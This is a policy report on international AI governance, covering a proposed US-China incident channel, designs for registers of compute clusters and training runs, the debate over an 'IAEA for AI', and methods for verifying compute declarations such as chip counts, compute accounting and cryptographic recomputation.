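*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a channel limited to the two countries, because they lead in AI and a small group is easier to coordinate. Staff should exchange only technical information about incidents and send routine messages between emergencies to keep the channel working. Participation should be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments and no advantage for either side. The channel would cover misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and accidental effects across borders. Governments would handle clearly hostile incidents attributed to a state outside the channel.

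Excluding attacks by states would make the channel politically easier, but the exclusion would be awkward to apply. In the first hours of an intrusion, when the affected government most needs an explanation, nobody may know whether a state is behind it. It would be better to let either side use the channel to ask about any incident involving AI, then move the case to diplomats if the incident proves deliberate.

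Voluntary reporting also makes silence hard to interpret. If Russia launched a missile without notice, Washington would know that Moscow had broken an agreement. But if Beijing hears nothing about an AI incident, it cannot tell whether there was no incident, the Americans did not know of it, or they chose not to report it. The two governments could keep most messages voluntary but promise to answer a direct question within, say, six hours, so that a refusal to answer would be a broken promise.

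Chinese experts have also mostly asked for limited cooperation. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Xiao, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University, found it remarkable that two such powers had gone more than two years without official AI talks. Another argument from Tsinghua is that a sweeping framework is unrealistic and that the governments should choose narrow subjects on which both clearly face the same risk. These include technical exchanges on safety testing, exercises with simulated accidents, agreed terminology and a way to report incidents. Exercises seem especially worthwhile because officials would find out whether a message reaches the right people before a real incident.

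Chinese officials present reciprocity as a condition for the whole relationship. The summary of He's November call describes the aim as strategic stability "based on respect, fairness and reciprocity". Chinese officials also want to discuss rules, not just exchange warnings. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should guard against risks but also discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

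Reciprocity would be hard to achieve even if both governments acted in good faith. American companies mostly run their best models on their own servers, where they can see misuse and some malfunctions. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so other people run the models on computers the developers cannot monitor. The Chinese government might therefore know less about incidents involving Chinese models and send fewer warnings, which the US government could mistake for concealment. Brookings lists how to approach open-source models among the issues the dialogue still has to address. A fair rule would require each side to report what it knows, without expecting both to report the same number of incidents.

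A register of training runs would create a larger imbalance in the same direction, because the United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China. Washington would have many more runs to declare, so Beijing would learn more from the exchange. That may help explain why Washington has proposed alerts rather than declarations.

### Links among larger groups

The network of national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, is the closest thing to a working exchange among several governments. It began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

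Its members have mainly exchanged testing methods and results. In the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean staff ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. In 2025 a larger group tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud and cyberattacks. This work makes results from different countries easier to compare, but it does not include notice of new training runs.

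In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Both governments therefore knew the test results before the public had the models. Because the companies volunteered access, the tests are a precedent for sharing results between allies but not for a duty to declare.

The United Nations, whose membership is much wider, has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A General Assembly resolution set it up for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share good practice, according to the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres went further, calling on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. An independent overseer would need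 declarations, but the appeal does not oblige anyone to provide them.

The Trump administration is very unlikely to support it. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Wang, by contrast, has called for global rules. For now, a bilateral channel is the form of cooperation that both governments accept, even though other countries would also need a warning if an escaped model spread.

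The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, offers a partial way around this. The Next Web reported that month that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but agreed no deadlines or common risk limits. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. If OpenAI keeps its promise, the French government could hear about an accident with an American model directly from the company, perhaps before the US government had decided whether to tell China.

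## Proposals for an international register of clusters and training runs

Some governments have begun promising to warn each other about AI accidents, but no international body receives notice of large training runs. Researchers have drafted several designs for such a body. Three of the most detailed differ sharply in how much information would leave the country where the training takes place.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would register almost every AI cluster in the world and ban large training runs. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that monitors companies and clusters, with access to chips as the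 reward for membership. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) would leave the details to national regulators and have an international body certify that each country regulates AI properly.

| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest cluster covered | Just over 16 H100-equivalents | Only the largest, with no fixed number | 1,000 AI chips, as an example |
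| Smallest run covered | 10^22 FLOP | About 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, as an example |
| Who reports | Governments | Companies, at first to their own governments | Companies |
| Who receives the details | A central technical body | National institutes, later an international agency | The national regulator |
| Penalty for a breach | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | No more advanced chips | No more advanced chips, and a ban on AI products |

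### A register with a ceiling

The MIRI draft is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban would last, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to control such a system. The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each has a veto, and a technical body under a director-general would do the daily work.

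Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would give the technical body a list of its clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents. The list would include each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States would update it at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would stay under the same rules until the technical body had arranged for someone to certify their destruction.

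Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, but a university department might. A single rack of Nvidia's newer chips would exceed the limit. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on the same job, so an owner could not avoid registration by spreading a cluster over several rooms.

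For training runs, the draft sets bands:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report and approval before the run starts |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The last row covers models trained before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments cannot stop people from using these models, but they could stop large improvements to them. The draft also counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower a run's count by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

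To get approval for a run in the middle band, a state would have to show the technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. The body's staff would read them at the training site or through a secure system that logs access. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. The technical body could later ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model's behaviour looked dangerous.

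The draft asks for code and data because it bans most new training methods as well as large runs, and a compute total does not show whether a developer has invented a better method.

The two published versions of the draft differ on who may read a declaration. In the version on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book arguing for a halt, the central body keeps declared runs confidential unless it decides that a run violates the treaty, in which case it gives every member enough information to judge for itself. The body has 30 days to object to a run, which it can extend. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the technical body shares declared runs with the United States and China so that both can check them independently.

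Strict confidentiality suits a ban, because members mainly need to know that nobody has exceeded the ceiling. But confidentiality would make the register nearly useless as a warning system, since a government would hear about a foreign run only if it broke the rules. The other version informs the two governments with the most computing capacity and leaves other governments to rely on them.

Under the draft, members would first respond to cheating with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt the project. The draft also requires states to gather their chips in declared facilities, and one stated reason is that other members could then disable the chips more easily. Iran's experience suggests that governments would take the risk of exposing their chips this way very seriously.

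### Why the thresholds are so low

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can predict how much compute it would take to produce a dangerous model, and that the world might not get a second chance if it set the limit too high. They also want the limit to leave a margin for better algorithms. Historically, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over six years, a run at the 10^24 FLOP ceiling would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^27 FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms, though its supporters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

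The 16-chip limit follows from the limits on runs. Sixteen H100s at their peak speed need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. An unregistered cluster would be too slow to exceed the ceiling in any useful time.

The obvious objection is that the thresholds are far below the compute developers now use. The largest runs of late 2026 use about a thousand times as much as the ceiling allows. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of its peak speed passes the reporting threshold in about four minutes and the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. The ceiling would also have ruled out smaller models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Every leading developer would have to stop training new general models, however careful it was.

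Scher and colleagues accept this. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and they note that the naval treaty of 1922 required the great powers to scrap existing warships. They also concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Whether someone sees reason to accept the thresholds or to raise them depends largely on whether they share Scher and colleagues' estimate of the danger, so arguing about the thresholds alone will not settle much.

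Low thresholds are also harder to enforce. According to the draft, intelligence services can probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. To find the many clusters between 16 and 10,000, inspectors would depend heavily on sales records and on the police of the country they were checking.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar ban, with a global registry of chips and limits on chip production. It also proposes that an expert panel adjust the threshold whenever tests show that a model has reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. This is its most useful idea for other designs, including registers without a ban.

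### An agency backed by chip exports

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would develop safety standards for the five to ten companies able to carry out the largest training runs, monitor their compliance, and help other countries share in the benefits of AI. Belfield expects the agency to grow in stages out of the network of national AI safety institutes. The institutes would first test models and exchange results, then agree on common standards. Later, the agency would check whether companies had followed their published policies, try out remote monitoring, and finally inspect the largest data centres.

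In one example from Belfield's paper, an institute tells its partners that a company intends to begin training on 1 September. This is close to the notification that other governments would want. It names the developer, arrives before the run and reveals nothing about the method. Most governments would find it more useful than a confidential copy of the training code.

The proposal is weakest on how the institutes would get this information, since the American order that required companies to report large runs is no longer in force. Belfield also expects China to stay out at first, because of hostility between it and the United States, Chinese anger over chip controls and fears of spying. The agency would then cover most of the world's AI computing but give its members no new information about China, the country that worries many of them most.

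The Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to join. Its members would export large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts nuclear exports to countries without IAEA safeguards. Belfield thinks the threat would be effective for two reasons:

- Very few suppliers would have to cooperate. Each dual-use nuclear item has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three, all in the United States or in places friendly to it.
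- Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile enough of them to stop caring about future deliveries.

The first step would be a registry of chips, each with its own identifier. Belfield suggests starting with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The companies would record every transfer of a chip, from its manufacture to its destruction.

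The agency could use such records to check declarations of clusters. If suppliers had delivered 500,000 H100-equivalents to a country and its declared clusters contained 440,000, the agency would ask about the other 60,000. Some would be broken or in clusters below the threshold, but 60,000 H100s working together could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks.

A register would not list smuggled chips under the right country. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. At $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, too few for one of today's largest training runs but about 300 times the MIRI draft's limit for an unregistered cluster.

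China is a bigger problem for the scheme. A developer using all of Huawei's site at Horinger, at 40% of its peak speed, could already complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in just over five weeks, although Belfield judged in 2024 that China was years if not decades from making its own equivalent of the best chips. Denying China foreign chips would slow its developers, but they could still carry out runs that other governments would want to know about.

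Chip access works best as an incentive for countries that import chips and cannot make them, such as the Gulf states and much of Southeast Asia. Belfield worries that one of these countries might become a "compute haven", where companies train models under weak rules. But the United States has already eased the United Arab Emirates' access to chips without requiring notice of training runs in return, so a future agency would have less to offer the Emirates.

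### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues take their model from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards and audits governments' ability to supervise their airlines, but it does not license airlines itself. Other governments act on the results. The US aviation authority, for example, can ban flights to the United States by all airlines from a country with poor oversight. The Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering, similarly checks whether a country's laws work in practice and publishes lists of those that fall short.

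An International AI Organization would certify countries' regulation of AI. To earn a certificate, a country might have to license training runs above about 10^24 FLOP, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Before a run, the company would tell its national regulator about the training procedure, the data and the hardware. Data centres would account for every chip they bought and report customers who trained frontier models. The international body would study the country's laws and how well officials enforced them, and it would normally not see companies' files.

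Trager and colleagues suggest that, to be certified, a country should have to ban exports of advanced chips to uncertified countries and imports of products that depend on those countries' AI. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement usually takes effort by other governments, and each would rather leave it to someone else. If the bans were already law in every member country, governments would have to act to avoid imposing them. The drawback is that if a large market left, several others might follow.

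The chip ban is practical because several governments already control chip exports, but the import ban is much less practical. Officials can stop an aircraft from landing, but they cannot tell from a bridge design or a piece of software which model helped to produce it. The proposal acknowledges that software is hard to control and expects the law to develop. The United States and China also seem unlikely to shut out each other's goods over a failed audit.

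The United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity but would fail the first audit, because no federal law requires companies to report a training run or obtain a licence for one. The EU's rules come closer to passing, but they require notification rather than a licence.

The design covers only civilian AI, so a government could take its largest run out of the system by moving it into a military or intelligence laboratory. Trager and colleagues chose this limit because they expect progress on military AI to be slow and think civilian rules can provide practice. The choice was reasonable in 2023, but the system would provide no information about the projects most likely to alarm a rival.

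### Where to keep the data

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) distinguishes between two kinds of oversight. In the first, a body monitors whether countries adopt and enforce good rules, while in the second, which is more intrusive, an international body would detect and inspect large data centres.

The choice of proposal determines what a third country learns about a training run. If an American company planned a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in Texas, the run would be illegal under the MIRI draft. Under Belfield's scheme, the American institute might tell Japan the planned start date. Under certification, Japan would know only whether the United States had a certificate.

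The main argument for keeping data at home is that it protects secrets. Inspectors thorough enough to judge whether a leading company's model is safe would probably learn how the company built it, and some governments would join partly to find out. Certification would not prevent every leak, because good technical standards contain knowledge about how the best models work, but it would keep most details in a country that already has them.

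Self-inspection is less credible than inspection by an outside body. Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, once compared the agency's inspections to those of a lift company. If a sign said that the building's owner had inspected the lift, he said, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility". Trager and colleagues quote this to explain why small states might ask the international body to monitor companies for them. It is also a good argument against letting the two largest AI powers vouch for themselves.

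In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Choussat and Khoja propose that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to internal messages, code and records of chip use. They argue that this would do the companies little harm, because secrets already leak when staff change jobs or hackers break in, and both governments can steal most of them anyway.

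That seems to understate the risk. Stealing secrets takes time, often fails and yields only part of what a company knows, while an official inspector would get nearly all of it at once. Their argument is stronger for the agreement they want, which would slow development, because a stolen method is worth less if nobody may use it in a larger run, whereas companies under a register alone would still be competing.

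As a compromise, the national regulator could keep the technical file on each run and send only a short notice abroad. International auditors could examine how the regulator prepared its notices without collecting the files. Each of these elements appears in at least one of the three designs, but none of the designs combines them all.

### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

In 2023 Sam Altman and UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Critics quickly objected that AI and nuclear technology were too different. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) says the nuclear approach "would not work at all well". This judgement rests on several claims, some stronger than others.

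AI is intangible, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another, whereas a state that wants a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. It argues that chips do not meet this test, because smugglers move them, China can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.

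Belfield replies that although the finished model may be intangible, the largest training runs need enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity. An agency could not track copies of a model as inspectors track plutonium, but it could keep a list of the places able to train a large one. The cartel argument also applies mainly to Belfield's chip agreement. A register does not have to deny anything to anyone, so it would remain useful despite some smuggling, as long as it listed most large clusters. Better algorithms are the more serious threat, because they would make the list less informative even if every entry were correct.

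A second claim is that governments do not agree on the danger. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues that states act together only once they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. The atomic bombs of 1945 had settled both questions for nuclear weapons before states founded the IAEA. In 2023 it was much less clear how AI might cause a catastrophe.

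Agreement has grown since then. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another model. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. The US and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a channel for incidents, but they disagree about the main danger and about whether an international body should deal with it.

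Stewart's argument is a strong objection to a ban but a weaker one to a register, because two governments can both want to know about a large training run even if they disagree about why it matters. Beijing might worry about American military power and Washington about Chinese cyberattacks, but the same notice would be useful to both.

Horowitz and Kahn add that a country's position changes as soon as it has a nuclear weapon, while the advantage from AI grows gradually with performance. The IAEA can define a significant quantity of plutonium because a bomb requires a minimum amount, but there is no comparable amount of compute. This is a good objection to a ceiling, which has to separate safe runs from dangerous ones, but a weaker one to a reporting threshold, which only has to produce a manageable number of useful notices.

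Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* lists private companies' lead in AI as another difference, alongside intangibility. This is the weakest of the objections. Plant operators already report to the IAEA through their governments, and private chemical companies accept inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States applied to its industry through a 1998 law. Companies have more influence over AI policy than most nuclear operators have over nuclear policy, but governments can still pass laws requiring them to provide the information.

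Enforcement is a harder problem, because the IAEA depends on the UN Security Council and its member states to punish violations. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, compares it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has a similar arrangement. In 2021 that agency suspended Syria's privileges for violating the convention, but tougher measures failed in the Security Council, where Syria's ally Russia has a veto. The two states with the largest AI programmes also have vetoes. Wasil still thinks an IAEA for AI would be worth having for its technical findings, provided nobody expects it to punish a great power.

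RAND, the American research organisation, suggests more generally that a nuclear-style structure may suit AI if the technology poses serious and broad risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. The largest training runs clearly meet the last two conditions. Small models that run on a laptop meet neither, so an agency modelled on the IAEA would do little to control them.

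The critics' alternatives also partly resemble the certification scheme. Horowitz and Kahn prefer bodies such as ICAO, the scheme's main model, but they want standards for how people use AI and show little interest in who is training which models.

### What members would get in return

The nuclear system rested on a bargain in which states that gave up nuclear weapons were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. The IAEA still both promotes and polices nuclear energy. The existing nuclear powers supported the arrangement because they shared a strong interest in keeping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Trager and colleagues note that the most powerful states' interests diverge more in AI.

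Most countries have few chips, so access to computing is the natural thing to offer them in return for joining a register. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. Countries with few chips could join with little effort because they would have nothing to declare, but information about foreign runs would not give them any computing. Belfield mentions a French proposal for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest, about 2% of the cost of the Abilene data centre.

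Freely available models weaken this offer, because a ministry that can download a model good enough for most purposes has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for chips. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, favours a body similar to the IAEA but warns that restricting open models without offering an alternative would lead people to use them in secret.

The United States and China need a different reason to join. The United States controls much of the chip supply, so it cannot be rewarded with chips, and China is trying hard to do without American chips. The MIRI draft offers each of them assurance that the other has stopped. That would be valuable if both governments feared superintelligence more than falling behind, but neither has shown that it does. Certification offers them access to each other's markets, but they could negotiate that without an AI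 organisation. The most realistic reward for them is probably information about each other.

### A register without limits

Each of the three designs includes a register that governments could set up without adopting the rest of the design. Scher and colleagues propose transparency and confidence-building measures before any ban. Belfield's chip registry could begin with six companies, and Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a registry of who owns AI hardware. People who disagree about whether to limit AI could therefore support the same first step.

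A register would be easier to agree on than a ceiling on training runs because no company would have to cancel a run or wait for a foreign inspector. Its thresholds could also be much higher. If governments registered clusters of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, counting linked sites together, the register would cover roughly the sites that intelligence services can already find. A cluster of that size would take about a month to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's existing notification threshold. Companies could still use clusters just below the register's threshold for smaller runs, but they would have less reason to build them that size because there would be no ceiling to evade.

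A government that rejects international control of AI will hesitate to join the register if supporters of a ban describe it as the first stage of one. The agreement could address this concern by stating that the secretariat has no power to approve or stop a training run, and that any such power would need a new treaty.

It is also harder to find something to offer countries when a register is not part of a wider agreement. The United States would disclose more than it learned, but countries that host foreign clusters could gain the right to be notified of large runs on their territory. That would give them a reason to join and put little burden on the companies. The United States could promote membership by making it a condition of easier chip licensing, even if China were not interested at first.

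Even without the power to stop a training run, the register would give other governments time to request talks or ask to test the model. If the developer's government refused, the others could do little more than prepare.

The register would also need a response to false or missing notices that is milder than sanctions. Members could ask the state to correct its entry within a fixed period and, if it did not, inform all the other members. Withholding notices from the offending state should be a last resort, because this worked badly under New START. Chip-exporting members could instead put pressure on the company responsible by delaying its new licences.

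## Checking a declared cluster without exposing company secrets

A government that receives a declaration of 100,000 chips and one large training run needs a way to check it, and the company will want the check to reveal nothing about how it builds its models. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that rules in the EU, the United States and China rely partly on developers' own reports, which do not replace outside checks. A visit alone is not enough either. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, even an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

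### From a goal to a checkable claim

Inspectors cannot test whether a country is open about its AI development, so governments first have to turn the goal of openness into concrete claims. Shih and colleagues examine this step in a joint US-Chinese paper, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds checking equipment, gives examples of such claims in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. One is that certain chips only run finished models, and another is that a training run follows agreed code and data.

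The goal of a register would be that other governments hear about every large run. In the case of the 100,000 chips, it breaks down into four claims:

| Claim | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|
| The site holds 100,000 chips of the stated type | A count and a sample of serial numbers |
| The declared run used about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | Logs, and recomputation of samples |
| The chips did no other run above 10^26 FLOP | An account of all their working time |
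| The country has no other cluster of this size | Chip sales, power data, satellite images, informants |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the task in a similar way. It adds a check on content, such as whether a model passed a safety test, which a register would need only if it included test results. It also points out that a dishonest state need only get past the weakest check, so excellent evidence for three of these claims does not make up for poor evidence on the fourth.

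Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches. Inspections and interviews would naturally count as oversight-based, signed records and repeated calculations as proof-based, and meters or network devices in the data centre as infrastructure-based. They also consider how the two countries could develop such tools in a way both trust, since each would suspect a device the other had designed alone. They conclude that the tools still need research, tests and talks with officials and companies to find arrangements acceptable to both countries.

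### Balancing the books for compute

Nuclear inspectors compare the material a plant should contain with the amount its staff measure. For a cluster, they could compare the work the chips were able to do with the work the company declared:

unexplained compute = (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds) − declared compute

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each running at 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations per second, can perform about 1.26 × 10^27 operations in a year. If the company declares 3.1 × 10^26 of these as training and 7.5 × 10^26 as serving users, about 2 × 10^26 remain unexplained, enough for an undeclared training run well above a threshold of 10^26.

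The 40% is only an estimate, however, and each percentage point is worth about 3.2 × 10^25 operations. An error of five points moves the total by about 1.6 × 10^26:

| Average share of peak | Total work possible (FLOP) | Unexplained (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 11.0 × 10^26 | 0.4 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 12.6 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 45% | 14.2 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 |

If the true average was just under 34%, nothing is missing. The same declaration could therefore come from an honest company whose chips were often idle or from one that left out three large runs.

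A checker would need to know the average share to within about three percentage points to tell whether 10^26 operations are missing. At a site as large as Colossus 2, one percentage point equals almost 5 × 10^26 operations. Large reprocessing plants have the same problem with plutonium.

Monthly accounts would make a large undeclared run easier to detect. The cluster can perform only about 10^26 operations in 30 days, so a run of that size within a month would use almost the whole site and leave little capacity for the declared work. As with plutonium, however, a constant error would add up over the year. A balance also does not show whether work declared as serving users actually did so. Totals are useful for spotting gross omissions, but they cannot establish that a declaration is complete.

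### Six layers of checks

Since every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining several. They group similar methods into layers, any one of which could in principle check everything from the chip count to the content of a run. They interviewed 18 experts and considered only activities that use thousands of chips for months.

| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
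|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | The most detailed view | Existing features may not withstand a determined state |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Technicians can add them to existing clusters | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals | Technicians can add them to existing clusters | Imprecise, and need a trusted cluster for the analysis |
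| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report false declarations in confidence | Nearly ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple, with many precedents | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Needs no cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check the results |

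The layers also support each other. A company that tampered with a power meter would need staff to do it, and one of them might tell an inspector. Satellite images, financial audits and camera surveillance are only supplements in this scheme, because none could settle any of the main claims alone.

### Counting chips and measuring their work

The number of chips is the easiest part of a declaration to check. Scher and Thiergart judge that inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed, if governments let them in. Inspectors would only need to check a sample of the chips. If 5% of the listed chips were missing, checking 100 randomly chosen serial numbers would reveal it with a probability of more than 99%.

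Measuring how much work the chips did is much harder. According to Baker and colleagues, chips run at below 1% to around 90% of their peak speed, depending on the task and the software, and training commonly reaches about 50%. Weather also affects the speed, which varied by 1–2% with the time of day when Meta trained its Llama 3 model.

One approach is to count chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 876 million chip-hours a year, and the declared work needs about 736 million if the chips run at 40% of peak performance. A cautious checker would assume more efficient software, so that no extra work could fit into the declared hours. But at 50% of peak, the declared work needs only 589 million chip-hours, and an honest company would have to explain the remaining third. Baker and colleagues suggest that the checker use a figure companies can realistically achieve, and perhaps help less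 efficient ones reach it.

Power meters offer another estimate, also uncertain because the energy a chip needs for each operation depends on the precision of the numbers, the temperature and the chip's age. Training software also often repeats calculations to save memory, so the chips perform more operations than the model requires. A checker could instead compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. Baker and colleagues expect all these external measurements to work best where a fairly small undeclared share is tolerable, a condition that a register meets better than a ban does.

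Limits on network speed could make the accounts much easier to balance. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a slow connection to everything else. The group can send text to users, but it cannot efficiently exchange the much larger volumes of data that a big training run requires. Such limits would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

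Suppose the company puts 60,000 of its chips into such groups and uses them only to serve users. Its training accounts then cover 40,000 chips, and a five-percentage-point error changes their total by only 6 × 10^25 operations. The unexplained work would be between 1.3 × 10^26 and 2.6 × 10^26 operations, so the checker could be fairly sure that the company had left out more than the threshold. However, companies like to move chips between training and serving as demand changes, and the limits would prevent this.

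### Proving what a run did

A company can let a checker detect changes to its records without showing the records up front. Its software runs a log file through a mathematical function to produce a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment, which the company gives to the checker. The string does not reveal the log, but a log changed afterwards would no longer match it. The company could hand over one string a day and show a particular day's log only if a question arose.

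*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, builds its main proposals on these commitments. The other important element is a way to run agreed tests on private data. As Lawfare describes it, one party runs a program on its own data and shows the other only the result, but the other can still be certain that the right program used the right data. Chips with a feature called confidential computing can do this by keeping the data encrypted and signing the result. Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips have this feature. Britain's AI Security Institute has used the technology in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

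That is enough for low-sensitivity work, but probably not between the United States and China, because Nvidia did not design the H100's version to resist sophisticated physical attacks.

The strongest evidence about a run comes from repeating parts of it. Suppose the company saves its partly trained model at 1,000 points during the declared run and gives the checker a cryptographic commitment to each saved model. Afterwards, the checker picks ten of the intervals at random, and the company supplies the saved models, code and data for them to a computer that both sides trust. The computer repeats the training for those intervals and reports only whether the results match.

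The chance of catching a falsehood is about 89% if a fifth of the record is false, but about 10% if only 1% is false. The lower chance is acceptable for a register that reports size in broad bands, because a small falsehood would rarely move a run into a different band.

Repeating 1% of the run would take 1,000 H100s about 90 days at the same efficiency. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $30 million. Even without cheating, repeating a calculation can give slightly different results, because the hardware does not always perform operations in the same order. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments these differences were small compared with the signs of a false record.

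To let others check the work it declares as serving users, a company would have to keep those users' conversations. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the conversations would add only around 0.01% to the cost of processing them, so privacy is the bigger obstacle.

Recomputation also needs a site. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre in a neutral country. Both sides would inspect and guard it, and nothing would enter or leave without the agreement of both. Each side might also have the right to wipe the data centre's memory in an emergency. They think construction could start immediately, but the security problems have no publicly known robust solution, so they consider the site's feasibility one of the main uncertainties in the field.

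A register would require recomputation less often than a ban would. The checker could usually place a run in a size band from job logs, without seeing the code or the training data, and recompute only in disputes.

Some Chinese experts are also interested in such methods. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security centre, Dong favours tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and argues that others besides developers could hold them. Such records would suit a government that wants evidence but dislikes foreign inspectors.

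### Searching for undeclared clusters

All these methods assume the checker knows where the chips are. Iraq, North Korea and Iran each left something out of their nuclear declarations, and an AI register would need its own ways to search for undeclared chips.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centers, because only a few companies make advanced chips, while developers may spread a large run over many sites. Inspectors could test the suppliers' records by tracking a random sample of chips from the factory onwards. Chips already in use are harder to trace because nobody kept such records when their owners bought them.

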